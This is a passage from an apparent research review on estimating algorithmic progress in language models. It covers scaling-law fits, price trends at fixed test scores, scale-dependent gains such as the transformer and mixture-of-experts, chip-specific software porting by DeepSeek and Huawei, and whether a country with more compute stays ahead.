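Ho and colleagues wanted a rate for language models in general, and few developers had trained old and new designs to exactly the same standard. They therefore collected test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation to them. It begins with a scaling law, an empirical rule that relates a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) to its size and its training data:

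*L* = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *c*<sub>2</sub>/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>.

*L*<sub>0</sub> is the error that remains however large the model is. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. To account for better algorithms, they assumed that a model from a later year behaves as if it were larger and had trained on more text. They replaced *N* with *Ne*<sup>*mt*</sup> and *D* with *De*<sup>*nt*</sup>, where *t* is the number of years since a reference date. Compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so better algorithms raise effective compute at a rate of *m* + *n*. The compute needed for a given loss then halves every ln 2 / (*m* + *n*) years.

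They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fitting. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, which is 99 log points or 2.7× a year, and people commonly round this to 3×. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.3× down to 1.8× a year.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Physical compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 22 billion, and algorithms contributed 42% of that growth on a log scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is sensitive to the estimated halving time. It uses the results of the ten best-fitting versions, whose median halving time was 7.8 months, while a halving time of 8.4 months over nine years would give about 7,400. Ho and colleagues also point out that no pair of models in their data shows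 a gain close to that large. Some gains may disappear at other scales, and the method cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

### When better algorithms attract more compute

The fitted equation assumes that all laboratories have the same algorithms in a given year. That is clearly false, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how much it could matter. Suppose the laboratory with the best algorithms also collects the most data, perhaps because the same good engineers do both. The equation accounts only for the difference in data, so its estimate of the effect of data, *β*, is too large. Because later models also use more data, the equation then attributes too much of their improvement to scale and underestimates algorithmic progress.

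The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A laboratory with better algorithms may need less data to beat its rivals and stop adding more once it does, while a weaker one compensates with scale. This makes data look less useful than it is and algorithmic progress look faster than it is.

In a simplified version with data alone, the equation becomes

ln *L* = constant − *β* ln *D* − *β<sub>year</sub>* *t* − *βε*,

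where *ε* is how much better a laboratory's algorithms are than the average for that year. The rate of progress is *β<sub>year</sub>*/*β*. Anyone who leaves out *ε* gets an unbiased answer only if it is unrelated to *D*. Whitfill simulated this using the real data sizes and dates from the earlier study. With true progress at 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between *ε* and the logarithm of *D* produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

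One piece of evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress, 99 log points a year, is too high. They found a *β* of about 0.04, but experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Taken at face value, the gap means that they overstated progress ninefold and that the true figure is about 11 log points a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two values of *β* could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Experiments in which researchers choose the algorithm and the amount of compute independently would give a more reliable estimate.

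### The price of a fixed level of performance

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly it gets cheaper, after training, to run a model that reaches a given test score. It took the lowest prices per token that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025, from archived copies of a price-comparison site, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. Counting tokens matters because newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps and can cost more per question even when each token is cheaper.

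There were three tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). The first had 138 prices for 93 models, and the last only 21 prices for 19 models. For each test they estimated

log(price) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> logit(score) + *β*<sub>2</sub>*t* + error.

The logit, ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)) for a score *Y*, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient *β*<sub>2</sub> is the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main results exclude any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since few buyers would choose it.

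Prices fell by 5.3× a year on the science questions (90% interval 2.4× to 11.5×) and by 11.7× on mathematics. The estimate for software was 4.7×, but the interval is so wide that prices might not have fallen at all. On the science questions, prices fell by 31× a year for models in the highest band of scores, compared with 1.7× for those in the lowest.

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models. Any company with enough chips can run these and sell access, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. If prices for models in general fall faster than prices for open-weight models, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins. They then divided the open-weight price trend by the improvement in hardware and attributed the rest to algorithms.

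| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (all models relative to open-weight ones) | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms (the remainder) | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The hardware row contains a small error. It is based on an estimate that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, but the calculation treats this as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Correcting this would raise the algorithmic factors to about 3.5×, and using the newer hardware estimate of 1.49× would lower them to 3.1×, so "around 3×" still holds. The choice of models affects the result more. With every open-weight model included, prices on the science questions fell by only 1.2× a year, less than hardware alone would explain. The authors think that developers of the excluded models were often aiming for something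 else, such as speed.

While the price of achieving a given score fell, the cost of running the best model rose by 3× to 18× a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as many, the best performance costs ten times as much. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress among the best-value models was associated with higher spending per question. The association was much weaker for mathematics and software.

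### Pooling the estimates

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli asked whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement without more chips. He combined four estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Evidence | Log points a year | Factor a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models | 117 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
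| Training compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Retraining old designs, counting only gains that are the same at every scale | 9 | 1.1× | 1/6 |
| Pooled | 92 | 2.5× | |

The pooled range for algorithmic progress is 1.5× to 7.5× a year (42 to 202 log points). Under the accounting identity, algorithms account for 36% of the growth in effective compute if they improve 2.5× a year, 21% at the low end of the range and 56% at the high end.

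Tadepalli gave half the weight to running costs because they determine how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. The three training estimates are more relevant to a country that wants to know how much its chips can do in training. Their simple average is 67 log points a year, or about 2×. The range probably understates the uncertainty, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate that compares models whose developers chose how much compute to use.

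### Catching up and moving the frontier

Other estimates are far higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites 6× a year for recent models, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from 3× to 60×. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different things.

Frontier progress is the rate at which better algorithms raise the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Catch-up progress should usually be faster, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can use distillation. The frontier rate belongs in the accounting identity, which describes how the best models improve.

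The 60× figure is a catch-up rate. It measures the yearly fall in the least training compute used to reach each level on an index of ten tests, among models released between 2023 and 2025. The fall ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, depending on the level. A weighted average across levels is roughly 60×, and the median is 16×.

Critics argued that a method with such a wide spread of results is unreliable, and that models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker algorithms might account for the result. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute, though nobody had discovered a much better algorithm in that week. But removing Grok 3 and another heavily trained model, Llama 3.1 405B, only lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×. Other problems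 are harder to fix, because newer models may have trained on questions like those in the tests, and the comparison ignores that reasoning models get higher scores partly by using more compute for each answer. Still, one of the critics agreed that 3× was too low for catching up.

The choice of rate matters a lot for a country with little compute. Suppose a laboratory can afford a tenth of the compute the leader used. If the compute needed to match the leader's result falls by a factor of 3 each year, the laboratory can match it after about two years. At a factor of 16 it takes ten months, and at 60 it takes less than seven months. This fall in the compute needed for a given capability is the access effect, and it only helps the follower reach a level the leader has already reached.

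### What counts as algorithmic

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by removing what chips and spending explain, so the estimate includes every other source of progress. Ho and colleagues measured only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They left out gains from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or work through problems, and from letting the model reason for longer. The estimates based on prices and test scores include all of these gains.

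*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author disclaims expertise in the subject, divides algorithmic progress into several parts. It estimates that improvements to the core learning method after the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) add up to less than 10× since 2018, far less than 3× a year would produce. Methods that let models handle longer texts are important but hard to express as a saving in compute. Other work makes fuller use of particular chips, but these gains are limited because a chip cannot exceed its peak speed. The rest is largely better data.

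The essay tests this on Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which cost 600 times less than the original. It suggests a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from fuller use of the chips and 8-fold from better training text. These are guesses that multiply to 600, and rental prices suggested a larger hardware gain of about 11-fold. Still, data could plausibly be the largest factor. A country can copy a published data set as easily as a published method, but text that a company pays experts to write stays private.

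Some gains can be counted under both compute and algorithms. Suppose a company buys more chips and finds that it uses only 40% of their peak speed, down from 60%, because the chips have to exchange more data. Its engineers then restore the figure to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, while an outsider sees only more chips running as well as before. Anyone who multiplied the company's figure by the growth in its compute would count the same improvement twice. The essay suggests that this inflates some insiders' estimates, including a guess of about 4× a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in 2025.

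The essay attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which small models learn from ever larger ones. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute in training. If so, some of the apparent algorithmic progress in the price data comes from extra training compute.

### Why the shares are not causes

The identity can divide growth into separate contributions that add up to the total only because it uses logarithms. If compute grows 5× and algorithms improve 3×, effective compute rises from 1 to 15, a gain of 14. Compute alone would have added 4 and algorithms alone 2. The other 8 requires both to improve, so no calculation can attribute it to one or the other.

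Different methods of dividing the credit give different answers even with the same data. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, a game theory technique that adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one reduces the model's predicted error. Algorithms received 19% of the credit for the step from a 2012 language model to GPT-3, and between 5% and 40% for most other pairs of models. The simple count in logs gave algorithms 42% for 2014 to 2023.

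Agreement between published shares can also be misleading. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, close to the 41% in the worked example. But that estimate assumes that task length grows in proportion to effective compute and then applies the same identity, so it mostly repeats the method rather than testing it.

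The identity also assumes that a better algorithm multiplies compute by the same factor for everyone, although some gains depend on scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested a related idea, that shared progress in algorithms changes how strongly test scores respond to training compute. The response was stronger in every later period than in 2022–23, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change.

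Hardware, spending and algorithms also influence one another. Companies spend more on training when better algorithms make the results more valuable, and researchers need chips to find out which new methods work. For example, Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth about a 7× increase in compute, but they add that it may also have made much larger training runs worthwhile. In that case, some of the progress credited to compute was due to an algorithm. A country that lost access to new chips might therefore not keep all of the 41% of growth that the worked example assigns to algorithms, because some of those algorithms would be less useful to it and others would take compute to discover.

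## Is algorithmic progress worth the same to everyone?

Algorithmic progress is probably not worth the same to everyone, although the accounting identity in the previous section multiplies every developer's compute by the same factor when algorithms improve. The two most valuable changes in language-model training since 2012 seem to have been worth far more to developers with a lot of compute. Many smaller improvements help at any scale, a few help small developers most, and some help only people who own a particular kind of chip.

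### Compute-equivalent gain as a function

The compute-equivalent gain of a better algorithm is the factor by which a developer would have to raise its compute to get the same benefit without it. If an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach a result that a new one reaches with 100, the gain is 3×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) treats the gain as a function *f*(*C*), because it can change with the amount of compute. The paper's formal definition measures *C* as the old method's compute. Here *C* is instead the compute a developer spends on the new method, which makes developers easier to compare. The developer then does as well as someone who uses the old method with *C* × *f*(*C*) units of compute.

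Suppose that two developers with compute *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> both adopt the new method. The ratio of their effective compute becomes

(*C*<sub>1</sub> / *C*<sub>2</sub>) × (*f*(*C*<sub>1</sub>) / *f*(*C*<sub>2</sub>)).

If *f* is constant, the second fraction equals 1 and the ratio stays the same. Laboratories with 1,000 and 100 units of compute that both gain 3× end up with 3,000 and 300, still a tenfold gap. If the gain is 3× at 100 units but 6× at 1,000, they end up with 6,000 and 300, a twentyfold gap. If *f* falls as compute grows, the gap narrows. If the gain grows as a power of compute, so that *f*(*C*) = *kC*<sup>*s*</sup>, a gap of *R* becomes *R*<sup>1+*s*</sup>.

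### Where the gains since 2012 came from

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They began with ablations, removing one modern feature at a time from a small transformer with 3.6 million weights and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

The gains were modest. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, a better position for the step that keeps the network's numbers in a stable range by 1.87, and a newer rule for adjusting the weights by 1.67. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates implied that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading earlier design, which reads text one token at a time, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that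 removing one part from a well-matched system reduces efficiency by more than adding that part originally improved it.

They then added published estimates for three things they had not tested: better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which divide part of the network into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. This brought the total to about 76×, still only about 1/290 of 22,000.

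Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, the largest with about 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each design:

*L* − *L*<sub>0</sub> = *AC*<sup>−*α*</sup>.

*L*<sub>0</sub> is again the loss that remains at any scale, and *α* measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. *α* was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The advantage was 7.9× at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, 77× at an intermediate scale, and 352× at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. These numbers understate the growth, because the 7.9× includes every improvement they tested, while the 352× includes only the change of design.

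The other gain that depends on scale comes from how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, DeepMind found with its Chinchilla language model that a roughly even split works better. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two splits perform about equally at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the published formulas that at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, switching to the even split was worth as much as having 3.7 times the compute.

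| Source of the gain at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements worth the same at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two gains that depend on scale therefore account for 88% of the total. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain is only about 20×, or 1.3× a year from 2012 to 2023, which is no faster than chips have improved. At the larger scale, the gain is 2.1× a year.

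### How reliable the extrapolation is

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP for transformers and 10<sup>17</sup> for LSTMs. The main result extends the LSTM curve to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, so small errors in the slopes matter a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction, holding the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

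The estimate of the LSTM's slope is less certain than the transformer's. Other researchers have measured transformers' slopes and got similar values, but few have studied how to scale LSTMs, and someone who tuned them better might find a smaller gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and left out everything invented after 2023, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason.

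Forethought suspects that this kind of training also works better at scale. It rewards a model for its successes, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has measured a gain function for it.

### A tenfold gap measured in two ways

Gundlach and colleagues' totals allow a rough estimate of how much a rising gain widens the gap between two developers. Between 10<sup>16</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, compute rises 1.3-million-fold and the gain rises from 20× to 3,360×, a factor of 168. The average slope is

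*s* = ln 168 / ln 1,300,000 ≈ 0.36.

A tenfold gap in physical compute then becomes a gap of about 23-fold (10<sup>1.36</sup>) in LSTM-equivalent compute. The fitted curves give almost the same answer, since 0.093 / 0.067 is 1.39 and 10<sup>1.39</sup> is about 24.

Yet if both developers use transformers, the gap in transformer-equivalent compute is still tenfold. The 23-fold and tenfold figures describe the same two models in different units. Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence, and it affects rates of progress as well as gaps. They considered a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which they assumed were always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The algorithmic efficiency of these models grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers. The growth relative to LSTMs comes entirely from using the same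 design with more compute.

A comparison of loss does not depend on the choice of unit. On the fitted curves, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute has 17% more avoidable loss (the part above *L*<sub>0</sub>) if both use LSTMs, and 24% more if both use transformers. The transformer lowered loss for both developers but increased the disadvantage of having less compute. Once both have switched, the relative gap in loss widens further only if their compute diverges or someone finds another method with a steeper curve.

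So part of the 41% of progress that the previous section attributed to algorithms is the transformer's lead over older designs, a lead that grew because companies kept buying chips.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided algorithmic advances into two classes in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Compute-independent advances help by about the same factor at any scale, while compute-dependent ones help little or even do harm at small scale but help at larger scale. They sorted seven well-known methods this way, using results from the original papers. They put the transformer's gain at 20× to 50× and that of mixture-of-experts at 7× to 11×, and classed both as compute-dependent. The methods they judged compute-independent had gains of 1.7× or less, although one of them also shortened training by other means.

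They also tested the methods with nanoGPT, a simple program for training models like GPT-2. They trained one model with about 50 million weights and another with about 110 million, each for 50,000 steps, and added one method at a time. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model took divided by the number the modified one needed to reach the same loss.

| Method | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
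|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token consults only some earlier ones) | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the network share memory) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalization (keeps the network's numbers stable) | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two combined with FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The disadvantage of sparse and multi-query attention almost disappeared in the larger model, roughly as expected, but neither method beat the unmodified model. The combined gain of about 3.5× is the main evidence that a developer with few chips can still make progress, but it fell to 1.8× when the model roughly doubled in size. The tests covered only two model sizes, both tiny and neither fully trained, so they cannot show whether the decline would continue.

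The two studies agree that the largest gains depend on scale and that the methods that work at any scale each add little. Sanderson and colleagues emphasize that export controls cannot stop all progress, while Gundlach and colleagues emphasize that limits on compute could slow it substantially. These conclusions are compatible, because a developer with fixed compute would keep gaining, but by factors of two or three rather than thousands.

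They disagree about mixture-of-experts. Sanderson and colleagues' upper figure is weak evidence because it comes from comparing the training time of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with that of a Meta model that differed in many other ways. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), by Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group, provides better evidence. They trained more than 300 models and found that the gain from mixture-of-experts over ordinary "dense" transformers rises steadily with compute. For one design, they predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. To check this, they used a trillion tokens to train a model that uses 0.85 billion weights for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion weights trained on the same text.

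If they are right, Gundlach and colleagues' constant 2× is too low, and a tenfold compute gap widens even when measured in dense-transformer units. Forethought argues that scale would then explain even more of past progress.

### Gains that shrink with scale

Better training data may instead help small developers most. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took random samples of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and applied five common filters that discard low-quality text. The strictest kept only 2% of the sample. Models trained on the unfiltered text did worst with little compute but best with enough compute, because large models could learn something even from poor text.

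However, filters will remain useful for a long time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that skipping them could become the best choice for the full archive at around 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as Grok 4 took to train. Their experiments used far smaller samples, so the date at which anyone reaches that point matters less here than the trend that a good filter is worth more to a laboratory with only enough compute to train on a small part of the web.

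Data also accounted for most of the improvement in an experiment described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. The researchers trained models with public methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better training methods 3.7-fold. Together, the newest data and methods improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, about half the usual 3× estimate. The researchers think they missed gains that appear only at larger scales, and that the data improvements might matter less for larger models. They scored models on fairly easy test questions, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed set of text, a measure that may capture less of the benefit of better data.

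For a country with little compute, published data sets could therefore be worth more than the latest architecture. But the largest models would still gain more from changes that depend on scale.

### Algorithms that need particular chips

The value of some algorithms depends on what kind of chips a developer has, as well as how many. FlashAttention, for example, cuts the time a chip spends waiting for data by splitting the work into pieces that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. Sanderson and colleagues gave it a compute-equivalent gain of 1× because it does the same arithmetic as before, but it cut the training time of their larger nanoGPT model from 484 minutes to 320. A chip with a different memory layout would need a different version.

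Low-precision methods likewise help only on chips that support their number formats. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, supports 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI puts the speed of one variant at 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second.

Such algorithms are partly embodied technical change, because only people with suitable machines benefit from them. Engineers can make them less dependent on particular machines by porting the code, which means rewriting it for another chip. Most AI software relies on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who said that software tuned for CUDA had made adapting to Huawei's chips slow and costly.

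In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek did much of that work in public. In April the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said that its software could run DeepSeek-V4-Flash on more than eight types of chip, including chips from Huawei, Hygon and Moore Threads, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026). In September, with Huawei's help, DeepSeek released versions of its basic software libraries for the Ascend 950. These use the same commands as its Nvidia versions, so developers can keep much of their existing code, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. DeepSeek says that matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, reached 99.8% of the chip's theoretical speed under some conditions, as reported in Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026).

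That figure covers a single operation. A whole service runs less efficiently, and even perfect software cannot make a chip faster than its design allows. In December 2026, DeepSeek disclosed that each Ascend chip serving live users earned about 37% as much per hour, at the same prices, as a rival chip it did not name, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*.

Technology news site TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* suggests how much of this performance came from porting. It reports that DeepSeek raised each chip's output 2.75× without better hardware, from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second, by improving the software and spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32. Memory speed mostly determines how fast a chip generates text, and the Ascend chip has half the memory speed of Nvidia's GB200. Reading a user's prompt takes much more arithmetic, and for this the Ascend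 chip was still only a third as fast as the Nvidia chip.

After DeepSeek published the code, other owners of the same chip could use it without repeating the work, but owners of other chips benefit much less. DeepSeek's program for running its models supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950, but not Nvidia's earlier Hopper chips, such as the H100, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. The program also favors larger operators, because the smallest setup that DeepSeek considers efficient uses 128 chips.

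Chinese firms have had more trouble moving training to domestic chips than moving inference, but some have now done it, at least in part. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes a Baidu model trained on more than 5,000 of the company's own chips, and reports that Ant Group came close to the performance of Nvidia's H800 using Chinese chips. A Huawei-led team post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models*. Huawei also says its chips were used for part of the training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When DeepSeek released the V4 models in April, however, Quartz (2026) reported that it was unknown how their training had been divided between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

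## Does the country with more compute stay ahead when everyone gets the better algorithms?

If two countries get the same improved algorithms and neither buys more chips, the one with less compute can then do what the leader could do a year or two earlier, but the leader stays ahead. How much that lead matters depends on what people use the models for. A small lead can decide which of two rival stock traders wins, but it doesn't stop the follower from reaching a dangerous capability that the leader already has.

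### Access and performance

The model by Pilz and colleagues builds on the chain of functions from the opening section. On a graph of performance against spending, the curve slopes upward, and a cheaper chip or a more efficient algorithm moves the whole curve up and to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect, which lets followers catch up because a given level of performance costs less. The upward shift is the performance effect, which raises the performance a fixed budget can buy.

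Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This drop in cost let people with $5 train a program they couldn't have afforded before, and it let people with $1,000 train a better one.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual who each want a model with "Capability X", such as solving coding problems. The capability appears once performance passes a certain level. As efficiency improves, the investor reaches that level first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the other two are well past it, and the investor may have discovered a new Capability Y. In this basic version, everyone's spending stays constant, every improvement reaches everyone, and people can use only the models they train themselves.

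### A tenfold gap in compute

In the earlier example, if algorithms improve 3× a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's starting level after ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years (25 months). At the 60× catch-up rate, it takes about 7 months. But if both countries' compute stays fixed, the leader's effective compute also rises tenfold in those 25 months, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of ten. Faster catch-up doesn't close this gap, because the follower still has a tenth of the compute and no better algorithms to copy than the leader's.

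*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the source of the 60× figure, gives a best guess of 20× for the coming year, with a range of 2× to 200×. At 20×, the wait would be about nine months, and the range puts it anywhere from five months to more than three years. The paper also compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and used about a tenth of the training compute. It scored higher, partly because it wrote much longer answers, which made it more expensive to run.

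In practice, compute also grows. Suppose the leader's compute grows 4× a year and the follower's 2×, while algorithms still improve 3× a year for both.

| Year | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Gap | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10× | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 20× | 120 | 6 |
| 2 | 160 | 4 | 40× | 1,440 | 36 |
| 3 | 640 | 8 | 80× | 17,280 | 216 |

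The gap in compute doubles every year, and algorithms that help large developers more would widen it faster. Yet the follower passes the leader's starting level after 15 months, because its own compute is growing too. The follower's lag in time grows slowly, from about 18 months after two years to about 21 months after three. The leader advances so fast that a modest lag in months can mean a huge gap in compute.

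The leader keeps its lead only while it keeps improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how countries could verify a pause in AI development, models a follower that is six months behind when the leader stops. In a version of the model where 61% of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, the follower catches up in 9.1 months. It takes longer than six months because the follower has less left to borrow as it gets closer. It has to finish catching up through its own research, which a shortage of compute slows down.

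### Ceilings and diminishing returns

Followers can catch up completely when performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute now gives the leader almost no advantage. The application can also limit how much a better model helps. For example, a voice control that only has to recognize a fixed list of commands doesn't improve when its model learns rare words.

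Even without a ceiling, each doubling of compute usually helps less than the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, worked out what this does to the leader's advantage. They used a published scaling law,

*L* = 1.7 + 1070 *C*<sup>−0.155</sup>,

and compared two developers who both start with $1,000 of compute. One always spends $1,000 while the other raises its spending about 3.6× a year. Both benefit equally from better hardware (1.4× a year) and better algorithms (2.8×).

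Under these assumptions, the gap in loss is widest after about 3.3 years, when it reaches 0.20 and the leader spends around $70,000. After ten years the gap has shrunk to 0.09, although the leader spends about $340 million and the follower $1,000. With an older scaling law, in which compute reduces loss more slowly, the gap would keep widening for about a decade before it began to close.

However, the ratio of the follower's avoidable loss to the leader's grows from 1.9 after 3.3 years to about 7 after ten. The gap therefore narrows when measured as a difference but widens when measured as a ratio, and the scaling law doesn't determine which measure is more meaningful.

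Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on a performance measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%, the follower's score converges on the leader's as long as the follower's effective compute also keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

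The gap between two models can narrow in accuracy per step while it widens in the length of task they can finish. If a model makes an error on a fraction *ε* of steps, and any error ruins the task, the longest task it finishes half the time has about 0.69/*ε* steps. A follower that errs on 2% of steps and a leader that errs on 1% can therefore manage tasks of about 34 and 69 steps. If the error rates later fall to 0.4% and 0.1%, the gap in accuracy per step narrows from 1 percentage point to 0.3, but the tasks are now about 173 and 693 steps long. The difference between the models would then be hard to notice for a user who checks every step, but more noticeable than before for one who wants to hand over a whole project.

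Fogelson and colleagues argue that export controls hold a country back only temporarily on measures of ability that have an upper limit. If a measure has no limit, a lasting gap in compute can sustain a lasting gap in ability.

### Thresholds and contests

Some capabilities appear over a narrow range of compute. A weak language model struggles to write coherent sentences, while a somewhat stronger one can power a chatbot. When an improvement first makes such a capability possible, only the largest investors can use it, and Pilz and colleagues expect them to face less competition, or even have a monopoly, until others reach it too. A company can use that time to build its model into products that customers find hard to leave, as Google did when it added its chatbot to its search engine and office software. This may help it keep its commercial position after it loses its technical lead.

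In a contest, a small lead can be worth as much as a large one. A trading firm whose program is slightly faster takes the profit, and a lawyer only has to beat the other side's argument. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that always goes to the best model, so the model with more compute keeps winning even if the two become nearly identical. Whether the follower has caught up also depends on the opponent. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now defeat the world champion, so the follower has caught up for the purpose of beating people, even though the strongest chess programs continue to improve and would beat the phone.

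### Secret algorithms and borrowed models

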